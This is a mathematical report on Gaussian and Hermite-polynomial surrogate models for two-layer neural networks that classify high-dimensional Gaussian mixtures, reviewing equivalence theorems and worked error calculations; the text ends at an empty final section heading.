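# Gaussian and Hermite-polynomial surrogates for neural networks that classify high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures

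## What is being classified, by what network, and in what limit?

A two-layer neural network multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each result to produce its hidden features, and adds these up using a second set of weights. Theorists study such networks because they are about the smallest models that can learn features from data, but the nonlinear function makes their errors hard to calculate. Theorists therefore often analyse a surrogate, a simpler model whose training and test errors approach those of the network as the problem grows. Gaussian surrogates replace the hidden features with Gaussian random variables that have the same means and covariances. Hermite surrogates keep the weights and replace the nonlinear function with a short polynomial plus random noise.

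Much of the early work on these surrogates assumed inputs drawn from a single isotropic Gaussian. In classification problems the data fall into groups, so the natural next model is a mixture of several Gaussians.

### The data and the network

Each example from a Gaussian mixture belongs to a cluster c, chosen with probability ρ_c. Its input x, a vector of d numbers, is drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and the cluster determines its label y. Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the simplest case, in which two clusters centred at +μ and −μ have labels +1 and −1 and the same covariance. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, allow any finite number of clusters, each with its own mean and covariance, and clusters can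 share a label. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, place four clusters at the corners of a square and give opposite corners the same label, so no flat boundary separates the two labels.

Researchers assume Gaussian clusters mostly because the mathematics is tractable. Loureiro and colleagues also cite two observations in favour of the assumption: the last-layer features of deep classifiers tend to collapse into well-separated clusters, and images from generative adversarial networks (networks that synthesise pictures) behave statistically like Gaussian mixtures.

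The network has p hidden neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector f_i, and these vectors form the rows of the first-layer matrix F. The output is

s(x) = (1/√p) · Σ_i w_i σ(f_i·x),

where σ is the activation function, for example ReLU, max(0, z), or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z). The number s(x) is the score, and for two labels the classifier answers with its sign. At the start the entries of F are random, scaled so that each f_i has length close to 1. With unit noise in every coordinate of x, the input f_i·x to each neuron then has variance close to 1.

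This report refers repeatedly to three ways of training this network. The one that needs the least computation leaves F at its random starting values and fits only the second-layer weights w. The outputs σ(Fx) are then called random features, and fitting w is a linear problem.

In *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, Demir and Doğan (2025) update the first layer F once. They hold w at its random initial value and take one gradient step on the squared error over n samples, with learning rate η. They then fit w on n new samples, because reusing the first batch would make F depend on the data used to fit w, which would make the analysis much harder.

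Full training updates both layers at every step. Refinetti and colleagues do this by stochastic gradient descent with a new sample for each update, so the number of steps equals n. Their trained network has few neurons, four to ten in most of the experiments, and its width does not change as d grows. They therefore compare a narrow, fully trained network with a very wide random-features network whose first layer is not trained.

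### Fitting the second layer and measuring the error

With F settled, ridge regression chooses the w that minimises

(1/2n) · Σ_i (y_i − s(x_i))² + (λ/2)·‖w‖²,

where λ ≥ 0 controls a penalty on large weights. Logistic training keeps the penalty and swaps the squared error for the logistic loss:

(1/n) · Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i s(x_i))) + (λ/2)·‖w‖².

Unlike ridge regression, logistic training has no explicit solution. Mai and Liao note that when λ = 0, no minimiser exists if some hyperplane perfectly separates the training classes.

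For linear classifiers acting directly on two Gaussian clusters at ±μ, Mai and Liao prove that squared loss with a well-tuned λ gives the lowest classification error among the smooth convex losses they consider, including logistic loss. This holds even though squared loss penalizes scores of 3 and −1 equally for an example labelled +1, when only the score of 3 classifies it correctly. Theorists who train with ridge therefore have a reason beyond convenience, at least on this data.

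Test squared error is the average of (y − s(x))² over new data, though some authors halve it. Misclassification error is the probability that the sign of s(x) differs from y for a new input. Its natural benchmark is the oracle error, the error of a classifier that uses the true cluster means and assigns each input to the nearest one. Weights that give a lower squared error can give a higher misclassification error. In the four-cluster simulations of Refinetti and colleagues, the neurons' weight vectors first line up with the cluster centres, which brings the misclassification error close to the oracle's. They then drift slightly away because a different configuration has lower squared error.

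### Why the dimension has to grow with the data

Textbook asymptotics keep d fixed and let n go to infinity. The estimated mean and covariance of each cluster then converge to the true ones, and reasonable methods all reach the same solution. Mai and Liao give the example of logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (a classical method that, on this data, classifies exactly as ridge does), which both recover the oracle solution as n/d → ∞. Because the differences between losses, penalties or activations vanish in this limit, it can't be used to compare them.

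The proportional limit, in which d, n and p all go to infinity while the ratios δ = n/d and ψ = p/d stay fixed, keeps the differences. Estimates of the data's covariance stay noisy in this limit because the number of parameters to estimate grows along with the number of samples. If the true covariance is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1, the sample covariance converges to it as n grows with d fixed. In the proportional limit, the sample eigenvalues instead spread over the interval from (1 − 1/√δ)² to (1 + 1/√δ)² when n is at least d (Liao and Mahoney, 2025, *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*). They range from 0.25 to 2.25 with four samples per dimension, and from 0 to 4 with one.

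The noise matters for prediction. For a linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares with n = 2d and noise of variance 1, the fixed-d formula of Liao and Mahoney puts the squared distance between the fitted and true regression functions at d/n = 0.5 for both training and new inputs. Their proportional-limit formulas, with the ridge penalty set to zero, give 0.5 on the training inputs and 1 on new ones. As n falls towards d, the error on new inputs grows without bound, while the fixed-d value rises only to 1.

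### How far apart the clusters should be

The distance between cluster centres must also stay of order one in this limit. Take two equally likely clusters at ±μ with identity covariance. The best possible rule is the sign of μ·x. For an input with label +1, μ·x is Gaussian with mean ‖μ‖² and standard deviation ‖μ‖, so the oracle error is Q(‖μ‖), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t. This error depends on the distance between the centres but not on the dimension d. It is 31% at distance 1, 15.9% at distance 2 (‖μ‖ = 1) and 2.3% at distance 4. If the distance grew like √d, the error would go to zero and every decent method would look perfect. If the distance shrank to zero as d grew, the error would go to 50% and no method could do better than guessing.

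*Inner-product Kernels are Asymptotically Equivalent to Binary Discrete Kernels* (Liao and Couillet, 2019) reaches the same condition through the optimal statistical test for two fully known Gaussians. When the covariances are equal, the mean of the test statistic scales as the squared distance between the centres divided by d, and its standard deviation scales as the distance divided by d. The mean and standard deviation are therefore comparable only when the distance is of order one.

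Methods that rely on distances between samples can barely detect clusters this close. For d = 1000 and ‖μ‖ = 1, the squared distance between two samples averages 2000 if they come from the same cluster, with a standard deviation of about 89, and 2004 if they come from different clusters. All the useful information lies along one direction out of a thousand, which training has to find.

How well can it be found? A simple attempt averages the vectors y_i x_i over the training set and uses the result in place of μ. (Ridge regression on the raw inputs reduces to this rule when λ is very large.) The average equals μ plus Gaussian noise whose squared length is about d/n = 1/δ. A short calculation then gives a misclassification error of

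Q( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + 1/δ) ).

With ‖μ‖ = 1, this error is 24% at one sample per dimension and 18.6% at four, and it falls to the oracle's 15.9% only as δ → ∞. The proportional limit is informative for this problem because the signal and the noise in the estimate are both of order one. An order-one distance guarantees only that the oracle does better than chance but still makes errors. Whether a particular network does better than chance depends on how the labels are arranged and how the network was trained.

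Clusters can also share a centre and differ in shape. For simplicity, the theorems of Demir and Doğan assume that all cluster means are zero and that each covariance is the identity with extra variance in a few directions. According to Liao and Couillet, an optimal test can exploit a covariance difference whose squared entries sum to order one, but many practical algorithms need a sum of order √d or more when n is proportional to d.

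### Hermite polynomials and the expansion of an activation

Within a cluster, the input f_i·x to a neuron with given weights is exactly Gaussian. Its mean, f_i·μ_c, is of order 1/√d when f_i is random and μ_c has order-one length. So to a first approximation, every neuron with random weights applies σ to a standard Gaussian variable z, whichever cluster the input came from. We can therefore expand σ in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs.

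The probabilists' version starts from H_0(z) = 1 and H_1(z) = z and continues by the rule

H_{j+1}(z) = z·H_j(z) − j·H_{j−1}(z).

This gives H_2 = z·z − 1 = z² − 1, H_3 = z(z² − 1) − 2z = z³ − 3z, and H_4 = z(z³ − 3z) − 3(z² − 1) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Their defining property is orthogonality under a Gaussian. The average of H_j(z)H_k(z) over a standard Gaussian z is zero when j ≠ k and j! when j = k. For instance, the average of H_1H_3 is the average of z⁴ − 3z², which is 3 − 3 = 0.

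Any activation with a finite mean square under the Gaussian then has an expansion

σ(z) = Σ_j (h_j / j!)·H_j(z), where h_j is the average of H_j(z)σ(z).

Because the Hermite polynomials are orthogonal, adding a higher-degree term never changes the lower coefficients, and the mean square of σ is the sum of the contributions h_j²/j! from each degree j. Subtracting the contributions of the kept degrees from this mean square gives the leftover variance, and its square root is the residual coefficient h*. The surrogate replaces the discarded terms with noise of size h*.

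For ReLU, the averages run over positive z only and have closed forms. The mean h_0 is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and h_1, the average of z² over the positive half, is 1/2. The next three coefficients are h_2 = (2 − 1)/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, h_3 = (3 − 3)/2 = 0 and h_4 = (8 − 12 + 3)/√(2π) ≈ −0.399. The mean square of ReLU is 1/2, so keeping degrees 0 and 1 leaves a mean-square error of 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 ≈ 0.091. Keeping degree 2 as well reduces this error by 0.399²/2 ≈ 0.080, to 0.011.

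| Degree j | H_j(z) | ReLU h_j | ReLU variance left after degree j | tanh h_j | tanh variance left after degree j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0 | 0.394 |
| 1 | z | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.606 | 0.027 |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 0.399 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0 | 0.011 | −0.36 | 0.005 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | −0.399 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

Tanh is an odd function, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so its even Hermite coefficients are zero. Its linear term accounts for about 93% of its variance, compared with 73% for ReLU. A surrogate that keeps only the linear term therefore discards more of ReLU's variance, mostly from the quadratic term, which tanh lacks.

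The line comes from the activation's Hermite expansion and is not the tangent at zero. Liao and Mahoney illustrate the difference with tanh. Its Taylor expansion at zero gives slope 1, which is right when the neuron's input stays close to zero, while its Hermite expansion gives slope 0.606, which is right when the input keeps fluctuating with variance 1. ReLU has no tangent at zero because it has a kink there, but its Hermite coefficients are still well defined.

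ReLU's later Hermite coefficients shrink slowly. By the general formula in *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024), every odd coefficient from degree 3 on is zero and h_j/√(j!) falls like j^(−5/4) over the even degrees, so the variance left after degree L falls only like L^(−3/2). Published tables need care because many authors divide h_j by √(j!) or by j!. The formula in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) also omits the alternating sign, which would make h_4 positive. This doesn't matter when only the squares of the coefficients are used, but it would make a polynomial approximation of ReLU inaccurate.

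Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU, as *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) does, sets h_0 to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. If the neuron's input has standard deviation b instead of 1, σ(bz) replaces σ(z) in the averages. This multiplies every ReLU coefficient by b, but it changes the relative sizes of the tanh coefficients, because a small b keeps the input in the nearly straight part of the curve and a large b pushes it into the flat parts.

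A shift in the mean of the neuron's input has a larger effect. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the ReLU coefficients for an input with any mean and variance. The average slope rises from 1/2 at mean zero to 0.84 when the mean is one standard deviation above zero. With random weights, shifts of that size occur when the clusters are a distance √d apart, but not when they are an order-one distance apart.

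### What a surrogate is for

The simplest surrogate for a ReLU neuron comes from the table. It replaces σ(z) with 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.30g, where g is independent Gaussian noise and 0.30 is the square root of 0.091. The surrogate has the same mean and variance as σ(z) and the same covariance with z, but it can be badly off on individual inputs. At z = −2, for example, ReLU returns 0, while the surrogate averages −0.60.

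The replacement is useful because the errors of a linear model with Gaussian noise can be calculated. These errors depend on the activation only through three numbers, h_0, h_1 and h*, so any two activations that share them have the same limiting errors. The replacement has to match the original model's errors, not its individual outputs. Liao and Mahoney define a "High-dimensional Equivalent" as a model for which the difference between a chosen scalar quantity and the original's goes to zero in the proportional limit, and Demir and Doğan require this of both the training error and the test squared error. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) recounts theorems of this kind for random features on a single Gaussian cloud, covering ridge regression and a broad class of other losses. A match in squared error does not by itself guarantee a match in misclassification error,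 which depends on how often the score falls on the wrong side of zero.

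## Why can random features be replaced by a linear map plus noise?

The surrogate 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.30g replaces one ReLU neuron. The p neurons in a hidden layer all receive the same input, so a surrogate for the whole layer must also reproduce the correlations between their outputs. In the simplest case, the input x is drawn from a single Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance, and the first-layer weights F are random.

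### The covariance of two neurons

Take two neurons whose weight vectors f_i and f_k have length 1, and let ρ = f_i·f_k be their overlap. Their inputs, u = f_i·x and v = f_k·x, are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ. The Hermite polynomials have a generating function,

exp(tu − t²/2) = Σ_j (t^j / j!)·H_j(u),

which holds for every number t. Multiply it by the same identity for v, with a number a in place of t, and average over x. The left side becomes exp(atρ), whose expansion contains only equal powers of a and t. Polynomials of different degrees are therefore uncorrelated even across neurons, and comparing coefficients gives j!·ρ^j for the average of H_j(u)H_j(v). Inserting the expansion of σ then gives

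average of σ(u)σ(v) = Σ_j h_j² ρ^j / j!.

The j = 0 term is the product of the two means, and the remaining terms sum to the covariance. For ReLU, the covariance is 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + ….

Two random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, with an overlap ρ of typical size 1/√d. For d = 1000 this is about 0.032, so the linear term of the ReLU covariance is about 0.008 and the quadratic term about 0.00008. For the covariance of a neuron with itself, ρ = 1, so every degree contributes in full. The higher degrees therefore behave like independent noise, because they add to each neuron's own variance but almost nothing to its covariance with other neurons.

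Small entries can still add up, because the covariance matrix has p² of them. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so the entries matter if they noticeably change the variance of some sum whose weight vector has length 1. The linear terms do, because they form the matrix h_1²FFᵀ, and the eigenvalues of FFᵀ reach about (1 + √ψ)², which is 4 when p = d. The off-diagonal terms of degree 3 and above have size d^(−3/2) or less. The square root of their summed squares is therefore at most of order p·d^(−3/2), or 1/√d, and they can't change the variance of any such sum by more than that.

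Degree 2 is a borderline case. Because ρ² is never negative and averages 1/d, the quadratic terms accumulate in the one direction that weights all neurons equally, where they add h_2²ψ/2 to the variance. For ReLU with p = d, this adds 0.08 to a variance of about 0.34. The quadratic terms rise together because when ‖x‖ is larger than usual, the inputs to all neurons spread out a little more. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, find the same direction whenever the second Hermite coefficient is nonzero. It is only one direction out of p, and odd activations such as tanh do not have it because their h_2 is zero.

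Apart from that direction, the covariance of the features approaches h_1²FFᵀ + h*²I. A simple random vector with this covariance and the right mean is

σ(Fx) ≈ h_0·1 + h_1·Fx + h*·z,

where 1 is the vector of ones and z holds p independent standard Gaussians, drawn separately from x. The surrogate also has the right covariance with x itself, because the average of σ(f_i·x)·x is h_1·f_i. That matters when the labels depend on x. For odd activations, Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, prove that the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the two covariance matrices shrinks like 1/√p, up to powers of log p.

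In the real network, a fixed function of x takes the place of the surrogate's noise z. If p is larger than d, the real features lie on a d-dimensional surface in p-dimensional space, while the surrogate's features fill the whole space. The full distributions are therefore completely different, and they can agree only on coarser quantities, such as the distribution of a score or the error after training.

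### Why equal covariances are not enough

*Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) gives two small examples in which features with matching means and covariances lead to different training errors. In one, each feature vector has a single nonzero entry, equal to ±√p, in a random position, so its mean is zero and its covariance is the identity. If every weight has to be +1/√p or −1/√p, every score is +1 or −1, and a loss equal to the absolute value of the score is always 1. With Gaussian features of the same mean and covariance, the score is a standard Gaussian, whose absolute value averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the smallest achievable average loss is at most about 0.80.

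The other example uses p independent random signs as features, and its loss is zero when the score is +1 or −1. A weight vector of length 1 with all its weight on one feature therefore has zero loss on every sample. With Gaussian features and enough samples per feature, the loss stays above a positive constant for every weight vector of length 1.

In both examples the best weights produce a score that is far from Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari call a set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if every vector in it produces a nearly Gaussian score, with an error that vanishes uniformly over the set. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the minimum training error has the same limit for the real and the Gaussian features when training is restricted to such a set.

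A hidden layer can fail in the same way as the random signs. If the second layer puts all its weight on one neuron, with w = (√p, 0, …, 0), the score is σ(f_1·x). For ReLU, this is zero for half of all inputs, so no Gaussian variable can match its distribution. If the same total weight is spread over all the neurons, the score is a sum of many small contributions, so a central limit theorem is plausible.

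### A central limit theorem for the score

The ordinary central limit theorem assumes independent terms, but the terms w_iσ(f_i·x) of the score are slightly dependent. Hu and Lu therefore use Stein's method, which relies on the fact that a variable s with variance 1 is standard Gaussian exactly when the average of s·g(s) equals the average of g′(s) for every smooth, well-behaved function g. If the two averages nearly agree for the score, scaled to variance 1, then the score is nearly Gaussian.

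The comparison treats one neuron i at a time and subtracts from every other neuron's input the part it shares with f_i·x. The adjusted inputs are uncorrelated with f_i·x and, because all these variables are jointly Gaussian, independent of it. An odd activation has mean zero, so the output of neuron i multiplied by any function of the adjusted neurons averages to zero. Only the effect of the adjustments remains. The adjustments are small because the overlaps are small, so a Taylor expansion is accurate, and its leading part, summed over all neurons, reproduces the average of g′(s). The remaining error is at most of order (1 + max|w_i|)/√p, up to logarithms. It vanishes as p grows if the largest weight stays moderate, but the bound is useless if one weight is as large as √p.

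The proof assumes that the activation is odd, which makes the mean of each feature zero and removes the quadratic term from the covariance. Hu and Lu regard this assumption as a limitation of their proof and expect the equivalence to hold without it.

The theorem of Goldt and colleagues does not need this condition, and it applies jointly to several scores and several projections of x on which the labels may depend. They state it for inputs σ(Ac) that a one-layer generative network produces from a Gaussian vector c, which has the same form as a hidden layer acting on x. The first-layer vectors must have length 1, the second-layer weights must stay of order one, and the activation must be smooth. A Lipschitz activation (one with bounded slope) such as ReLU also works, but the rate is slower.

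The first layer doesn't have to be random either. For the overlaps, it is enough that the sum of (f_i·f_k)⁴ over all pairs of neurons is much smaller than √p. This sum is about 3ψ² for random weights, so a small group of neurons can overlap strongly, as they may in a trained layer. Other terms in the bound require the second-layer weights to avoid certain directions. With a random first layer and a nonzero h_2, the direction to avoid is again the one that weights all neurons equally.

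All of this applies to weights chosen independently of the input. Goldt and colleagues conjecture that the scores stay Gaussian on new inputs when the weights are trained, and support this with simulations. A proof has to account for the trained weights' dependence on the training data.

### Replacing the samples one at a time

Hu and Lu trained the second layer of a tanh network with logistic loss, using d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1800, and plotted the scores on the training samples. The histograms were not Gaussian, and they departed further from a Gaussian as the penalty λ decreased. The central limit theorem therefore can't apply directly to a trained network on its own training set.

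Lindeberg's replacement argument, a classical technique for proving central limit theorems, avoids the problem. It replaces the real features with surrogate features one training sample at a time, retraining after each swap, until all n samples have surrogate features. If each swap changes the minimum training error by much less than 1/n on average, the total change vanishes.

To measure the effect of one swap, leave the sample out and train on the remaining n − 1. The resulting weights are independent of the missing sample, so the central limit theorem applies to its score s under these weights. Now put the sample back and retrain. The total loss rises by approximately

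min over a of { ℓ(a; y) + (s − a)² / (2γ) },

where ℓ is the loss, y is the sample's label and a is its score after retraining. The number γ measures how cheaply the weights can move to fit this sample without spoiling the fit to the others.

With the squared loss ℓ = (a − y)²/2, the minimum is (s − y)²/(2(1 + γ)), and the new score is a = (s + γy)/(1 + γ). Retraining thus moves the score towards the label, by half the distance when γ = 1. This explains the histograms, because the score is Gaussian before retraining and a weighted average of a Gaussian and the label afterwards.

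The rise in the loss depends on the sample's features only through s and γ. As p grows, γ approaches a value that depends on the covariance of the features, which is the same for the surrogate features. The joint distribution of s and the projection of x that determines the label is nearly the same Gaussian for real and surrogate features. The average rise in total loss therefore differs between real and surrogate features by about 1/√p. Hu and Lu define the training error as the total loss divided by p, so one swap changes it by about p^(−3/2). All n swaps change it by about 1/√p, because n grows in proportion to p.

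The central limit theorem needs the leave-one-out weights to be spread over many neurons, which the training objective does not explicitly enforce. For a random Gaussian first layer and a strongly convex penalty, Hu and Lu prove that the largest trained weight grows no faster than a power of log p, with probability approaching 1. Only this step needs a random first layer. The rest of their argument works for any fixed F with small overlaps and a moderate largest singular value, but they leave bounding the weights for such an F as an open problem.

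### From training error to misclassification error

In the setting of Hu and Lu, the label is a function of a single projection u·x, where u has length 1. On a new input, the score and u·x are jointly Gaussian in the limit. With an odd activation, both have mean zero, so the variance q of the score and its covariance m with u·x determine their joint distribution.

The proof obtains q and m from training errors. To get q, it adds a small multiple τ of the score's variance to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to τ at τ = 0 is the score's variance under the trained weights. A similar term gives m. Since the replacement argument also covers these modified objectives, the minimum has the same limit for real and surrogate features at every small τ. The limits of q and m then also agree, provided the surrogate's minimum converges to a function of τ that is differentiable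 at zero.

The result covers misclassification error as well as squared error, because it allows the classifier to pass the score through a function with jumps, such as the sign. If the label is the sign of u·x, the limiting misclassification error is

(1/π)·arccos(m/√q),

the probability that two Gaussians with correlation m/√q have opposite signs. The jump does make the guarantee weaker at finite size. In the central limit theorem the error bound shrinks like p^(−1/8), compared with p^(−1/2) for smooth functions.

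Hu and Lu also checked the equivalence by simulation with d = 200, n = 600 and a range of widths p. They tested a regression with ReLU activation and a ridge penalty, and a classification with tanh activation and logistic loss. In both, the network and the surrogate already had very similar training and test errors at these sizes. Their theorem does not cover the regression, since ReLU is neither odd nor smooth.

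### Dropping convexity

In their replacement argument, Hu and Lu track how far the trained weights move when one sample changes. Strong convexity of the objective keeps this movement small. Without it, the objective can have several distant minima with nearly equal values, and changing one sample can make the best weights jump from one minimum to another.

Saeed and Montanari avoid the problem by tracking only the minimum value of the loss, which barely changes in such a jump. They replace this minimum with a smooth approximation, mix the real features X and the Gaussian features G for all samples at once along the continuous path sin(t)·X + cos(t)·G, and bound how much the approximate minimum changes as t goes from 0 to π/2. The loss no longer has to be convex, and the model may combine a fixed number of scores through a further nonlinear function.

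For random features, the theorem requires an activation with mean zero under a standard Gaussian and three continuous, bounded derivatives, but the activation doesn't have to be odd. A smoothed ReLU meets these conditions after its mean h_0 is subtracted, but ReLU itself does not because it has a kink. The Gaussian features in this theorem have exactly the same covariance as σ(Fx), so they include the quadratic term in the equal-weights direction that h_1²FFᵀ + h*²I leaves out.

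The theorem requires training to choose second-layer weights w with ‖w‖ of order √p and a largest entry of at most order p^(1/2 − α), for some fixed α > 0. This restriction is mild, since a typical entry is of order one, but it is an assumption here, whereas Hu and Lu derive a stronger bound from their assumptions. Saeed and Montanari remove the restriction in one case. If p exceeds n by a fixed proportion, there is no penalty, and some minimiser has moderate length, then a sufficiently spread-out minimiser also exists. This is because, when p > n, many weight vectors give identical scores on the training set, and the shortest of them is spread out. In this case, they show only that the minimum training error tends to zero for the real features exactly when it does for the Gaussian ones.

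Test error is also harder to control without convexity, because two weight vectors with the same training error can have different test errors. Saeed and Montanari prove that the test errors agree under extra conditions on the Gaussian model. One sufficient condition is that any weights with a clearly different test error also have a clearly higher training error. For models that can fit the training data perfectly, they compare the lowest test error among all near-perfect fits, which also agrees under a continuity condition.

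| | Goldt and colleagues | Hu and Lu | Saeed and Montanari |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes equivalent | Distribution of scores for fixed weights | Training and test error | Training error; test error under extra conditions |
| Activation | Smooth, or Lipschitz with a slower rate | Odd, three bounded derivatives | Mean zero, three bounded derivatives |
| First layer | Fixed, with few large overlaps | Independent Gaussian entries | Independent random vectors of length 1 |
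| Second layer | Entries of order one | No restriction; the proof bounds the largest entry | Largest entry at most order p^(1/2 − α) |
| Loss and penalty | None involved | Convex, smooth loss with a strongly convex penalty | Convexity not needed |
| Labels | Depend on a fixed number of projections | Any function of one projection with at most polynomial growth | Depend on a fixed number of projections; binary labels need a smoothly varying probability |

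Squared loss and logistic loss with a ridge penalty satisfy the conditions in the middle column. The surrogate is therefore proven to work for a tanh network with a random first layer and a single Gaussian input, under both standard ways of fitting the second layer. For ReLU, the justification comes from the smoothed version of the activation and from simulations.

### What such a network can learn

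Under this equivalence, the score of a random-features network with an odd activation on a new input equals (m·u)·x plus Gaussian noise independent of u·x. This holds whatever function of u·x produced the labels, so the network can capture only the part of the target that is linear in x.

Suppose the label is y = g(u·x), and let c_1 be the first Hermite coefficient of g, which is the average of z·g(z) for a standard Gaussian z. The average of (y − s)² for a linear score s can't fall below the variance of y minus c_1². If g is the sign function, c_1 = √(2/π) and this lower limit is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. The misclassification error has no such limit, because a linear score with little noise has the correct sign almost everywhere.

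Now let the label be +1 when |u·x| exceeds 0.674 and −1 otherwise, which makes the two labels equally common. Here c_1 = 0. For any given value of |u·x|, the score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the misclassification error is 50%. Increasing n or p doesn't help as long as both stay proportional to d. An input has about d²/2 products of pairs of coordinates, and learning a general quadratic target takes on the order of d² samples. But when n and p both grow like d², matching means and covariances can give the wrong error even for simple targets, as *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* shows.

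The surrogate's noise makes even a linear target harder to learn. Apart from the constant h_0, the surrogate features are h_1·(Fx + √r·z), with r = h*²/h_1². Training the second layer is therefore linear regression on p noisy measurements of x, and r is the noise-to-signal ratio of each measurement. This ratio is 0.091/0.25 ≈ 0.36 for ReLU and about 0.07 for tanh.

The effect of r is easiest to see with unlimited training data, when the width is the only constraint. A standard random-matrix calculation on the surrogate gives the fraction of the variance of u·x that the best second layer fails to recover. It is r·M, where M is the positive solution of

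M = 1 / (r + ψ/(1 + M)).

The misclassification error for the label sign(u·x) then follows from the arccos formula, with m/√q = √(1 − rM).

| Activation | r | Variance lost, p = d | Misclassification, p = d | Variance lost, p = 10d | Misclassification, p = 10d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.36 | 45% | 23% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| tanh | 0.07 | 24% | 16% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

A linear classifier acting directly on x would make no errors on this task with unlimited data, so the random hidden layer only makes the problem harder. ReLU does more harm than tanh because its nonlinear part is larger. Widening the layer averages out the noise and brings the network closer to the linear classifier, but in the proportional limit the network can't outperform that classifier.

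## What does a Gaussian mixture become after passing through random features?

A random hidden layer turns a Gaussian mixture into another mixture with the same number of clusters in the same proportions ρ_c, because it acts on each input separately, whichever cluster it came from. The features of cluster c follow the distribution of σ(Fx) when x is drawn from that cluster's Gaussian. This is exact for every d and every activation, but the new clusters are not Gaussian. With ReLU, for instance, about half of the values of each feature in each cluster are exactly zero. A Gaussian surrogate for the features therefore needs each cluster's mean and covariance, and a proof that no other property of the feature distribution matters.

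### The mean and covariance of each cluster

Suppose first that every cluster has covariance τ²I and a mean μ_c of order-one length. Refinetti and colleagues express the moments of the features through three averages over a standard Gaussian z:

a = average of σ(τz), b = average of z·σ(τz), c² = average of σ(τz)².

(This c is unrelated to the cluster index.) With the Hermite coefficients defined for an input of standard deviation τ, a = h_0, b = h_1 and c² − a² = h_1² + h*².

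In cluster c, neuron i receives f_i·μ_c + τz. The shift f_i·μ_c is only of order 1/√d, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives h_0 plus the shift times the average slope of σ at τz. Integration by parts turns that average slope into h_1/τ. To leading order, then,

- the mean of feature i in cluster c is h_0 + (h_1/τ)·f_i·μ_c;
- the covariance of features i and k is h_1²·f_i·f_k;
- the variance of each feature is h_1² + h*².

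The cluster mean barely affects the variances. For ReLU with τ = 1, the variance of feature i is about 0.341 + 0.399·f_i·μ_c, and the second term vanishes as d grows. Clusters with the same input covariance therefore have the same feature covariance in the limit.

These are the moments of h_0·1 + (h_1/τ)·Fx + h*·z. When τ = 1, this is the surrogate already derived for a single Gaussian, except that x now comes from a mixture.

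To leading order, the layer therefore maps the cluster means linearly, from μ_c to h_0·1 + (h_1/τ)·Fμ_c. The next term, which is (h_2/2)(f_i·μ_c)² for neuron i when τ = 1, is quadratic in μ_c. For ReLU with p = d = 1000 and ‖μ_c‖ = 1, the linear shift has length about 0.5 across all neurons, and the quadratic shift about 0.011. A linear map preserves midpoints, so if the clusters of both labels have the same midpoint, as when each label occupies two opposite corners of a square, their images do too. This is why random features fail on the four-cluster task at this separation.

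Clusters a distance √d apart behave differently because f_i·μ_c is of order one. Refinetti and colleagues give the exact mean of a ReLU feature for any shift. With τ = 1, the mean is 1.08 for a shift of +1 and 0.08 for a shift of −1. The midpoint of these values is 0.58, but the mean for a shift of zero is 0.40.

### Clusters with different total variance

For a general covariance Σ_c, the input to neuron i has variance f_i·Σ_c f_i. With random weights this is close to τ_c² = tr(Σ_c)/d, the average variance per coordinate. If τ_c differs between clusters, so do the Hermite coefficients, and each cluster has its own surrogate:

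σ(Fx) ≈ h_0(τ_c)·1 + (h_1(τ_c)/τ_c)·Fx + h*(τ_c)·z for x in cluster c.

| | ReLU, τ_c = 1 | ReLU, τ_c = 2 | tanh, τ_c = 1 | tanh, τ_c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset h_0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope h_1/τ_c | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Noise h* | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio h*²/h_1² | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

For ReLU, the slope is the same in both clusters, but the offset differs. Within each cluster, all p neurons have the same offset, so the distance between the two cluster centres grows like √p, while the spread of the features in that direction stays of order one. A linear classifier on ReLU features can therefore separate such clusters perfectly in the limit, even if their input means coincide. The length of x is already enough to tell the clusters apart, because ‖x‖² is about τ_c²·d, with fluctuations of only order √d when the eigenvalues of Σ_c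 are bounded. Tanh has no offset, so two clusters centred at zero stay centred at zero and differ only in slope and noise.

With ReLU, the problem stays non-trivial if the total variances tr(Σ_c) differ across clusters by order √d or less. In the limit, the clusters then have the same slope and noise, and their offsets separate the centres by at most an order-one distance. Demir and Doğan's clusters have extra variance in a few directions. If this extra variance is bounded, it changes tr(Σ_c) by only a constant, so all clusters share the same coefficients.

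### The equivalence theorem for mixtures

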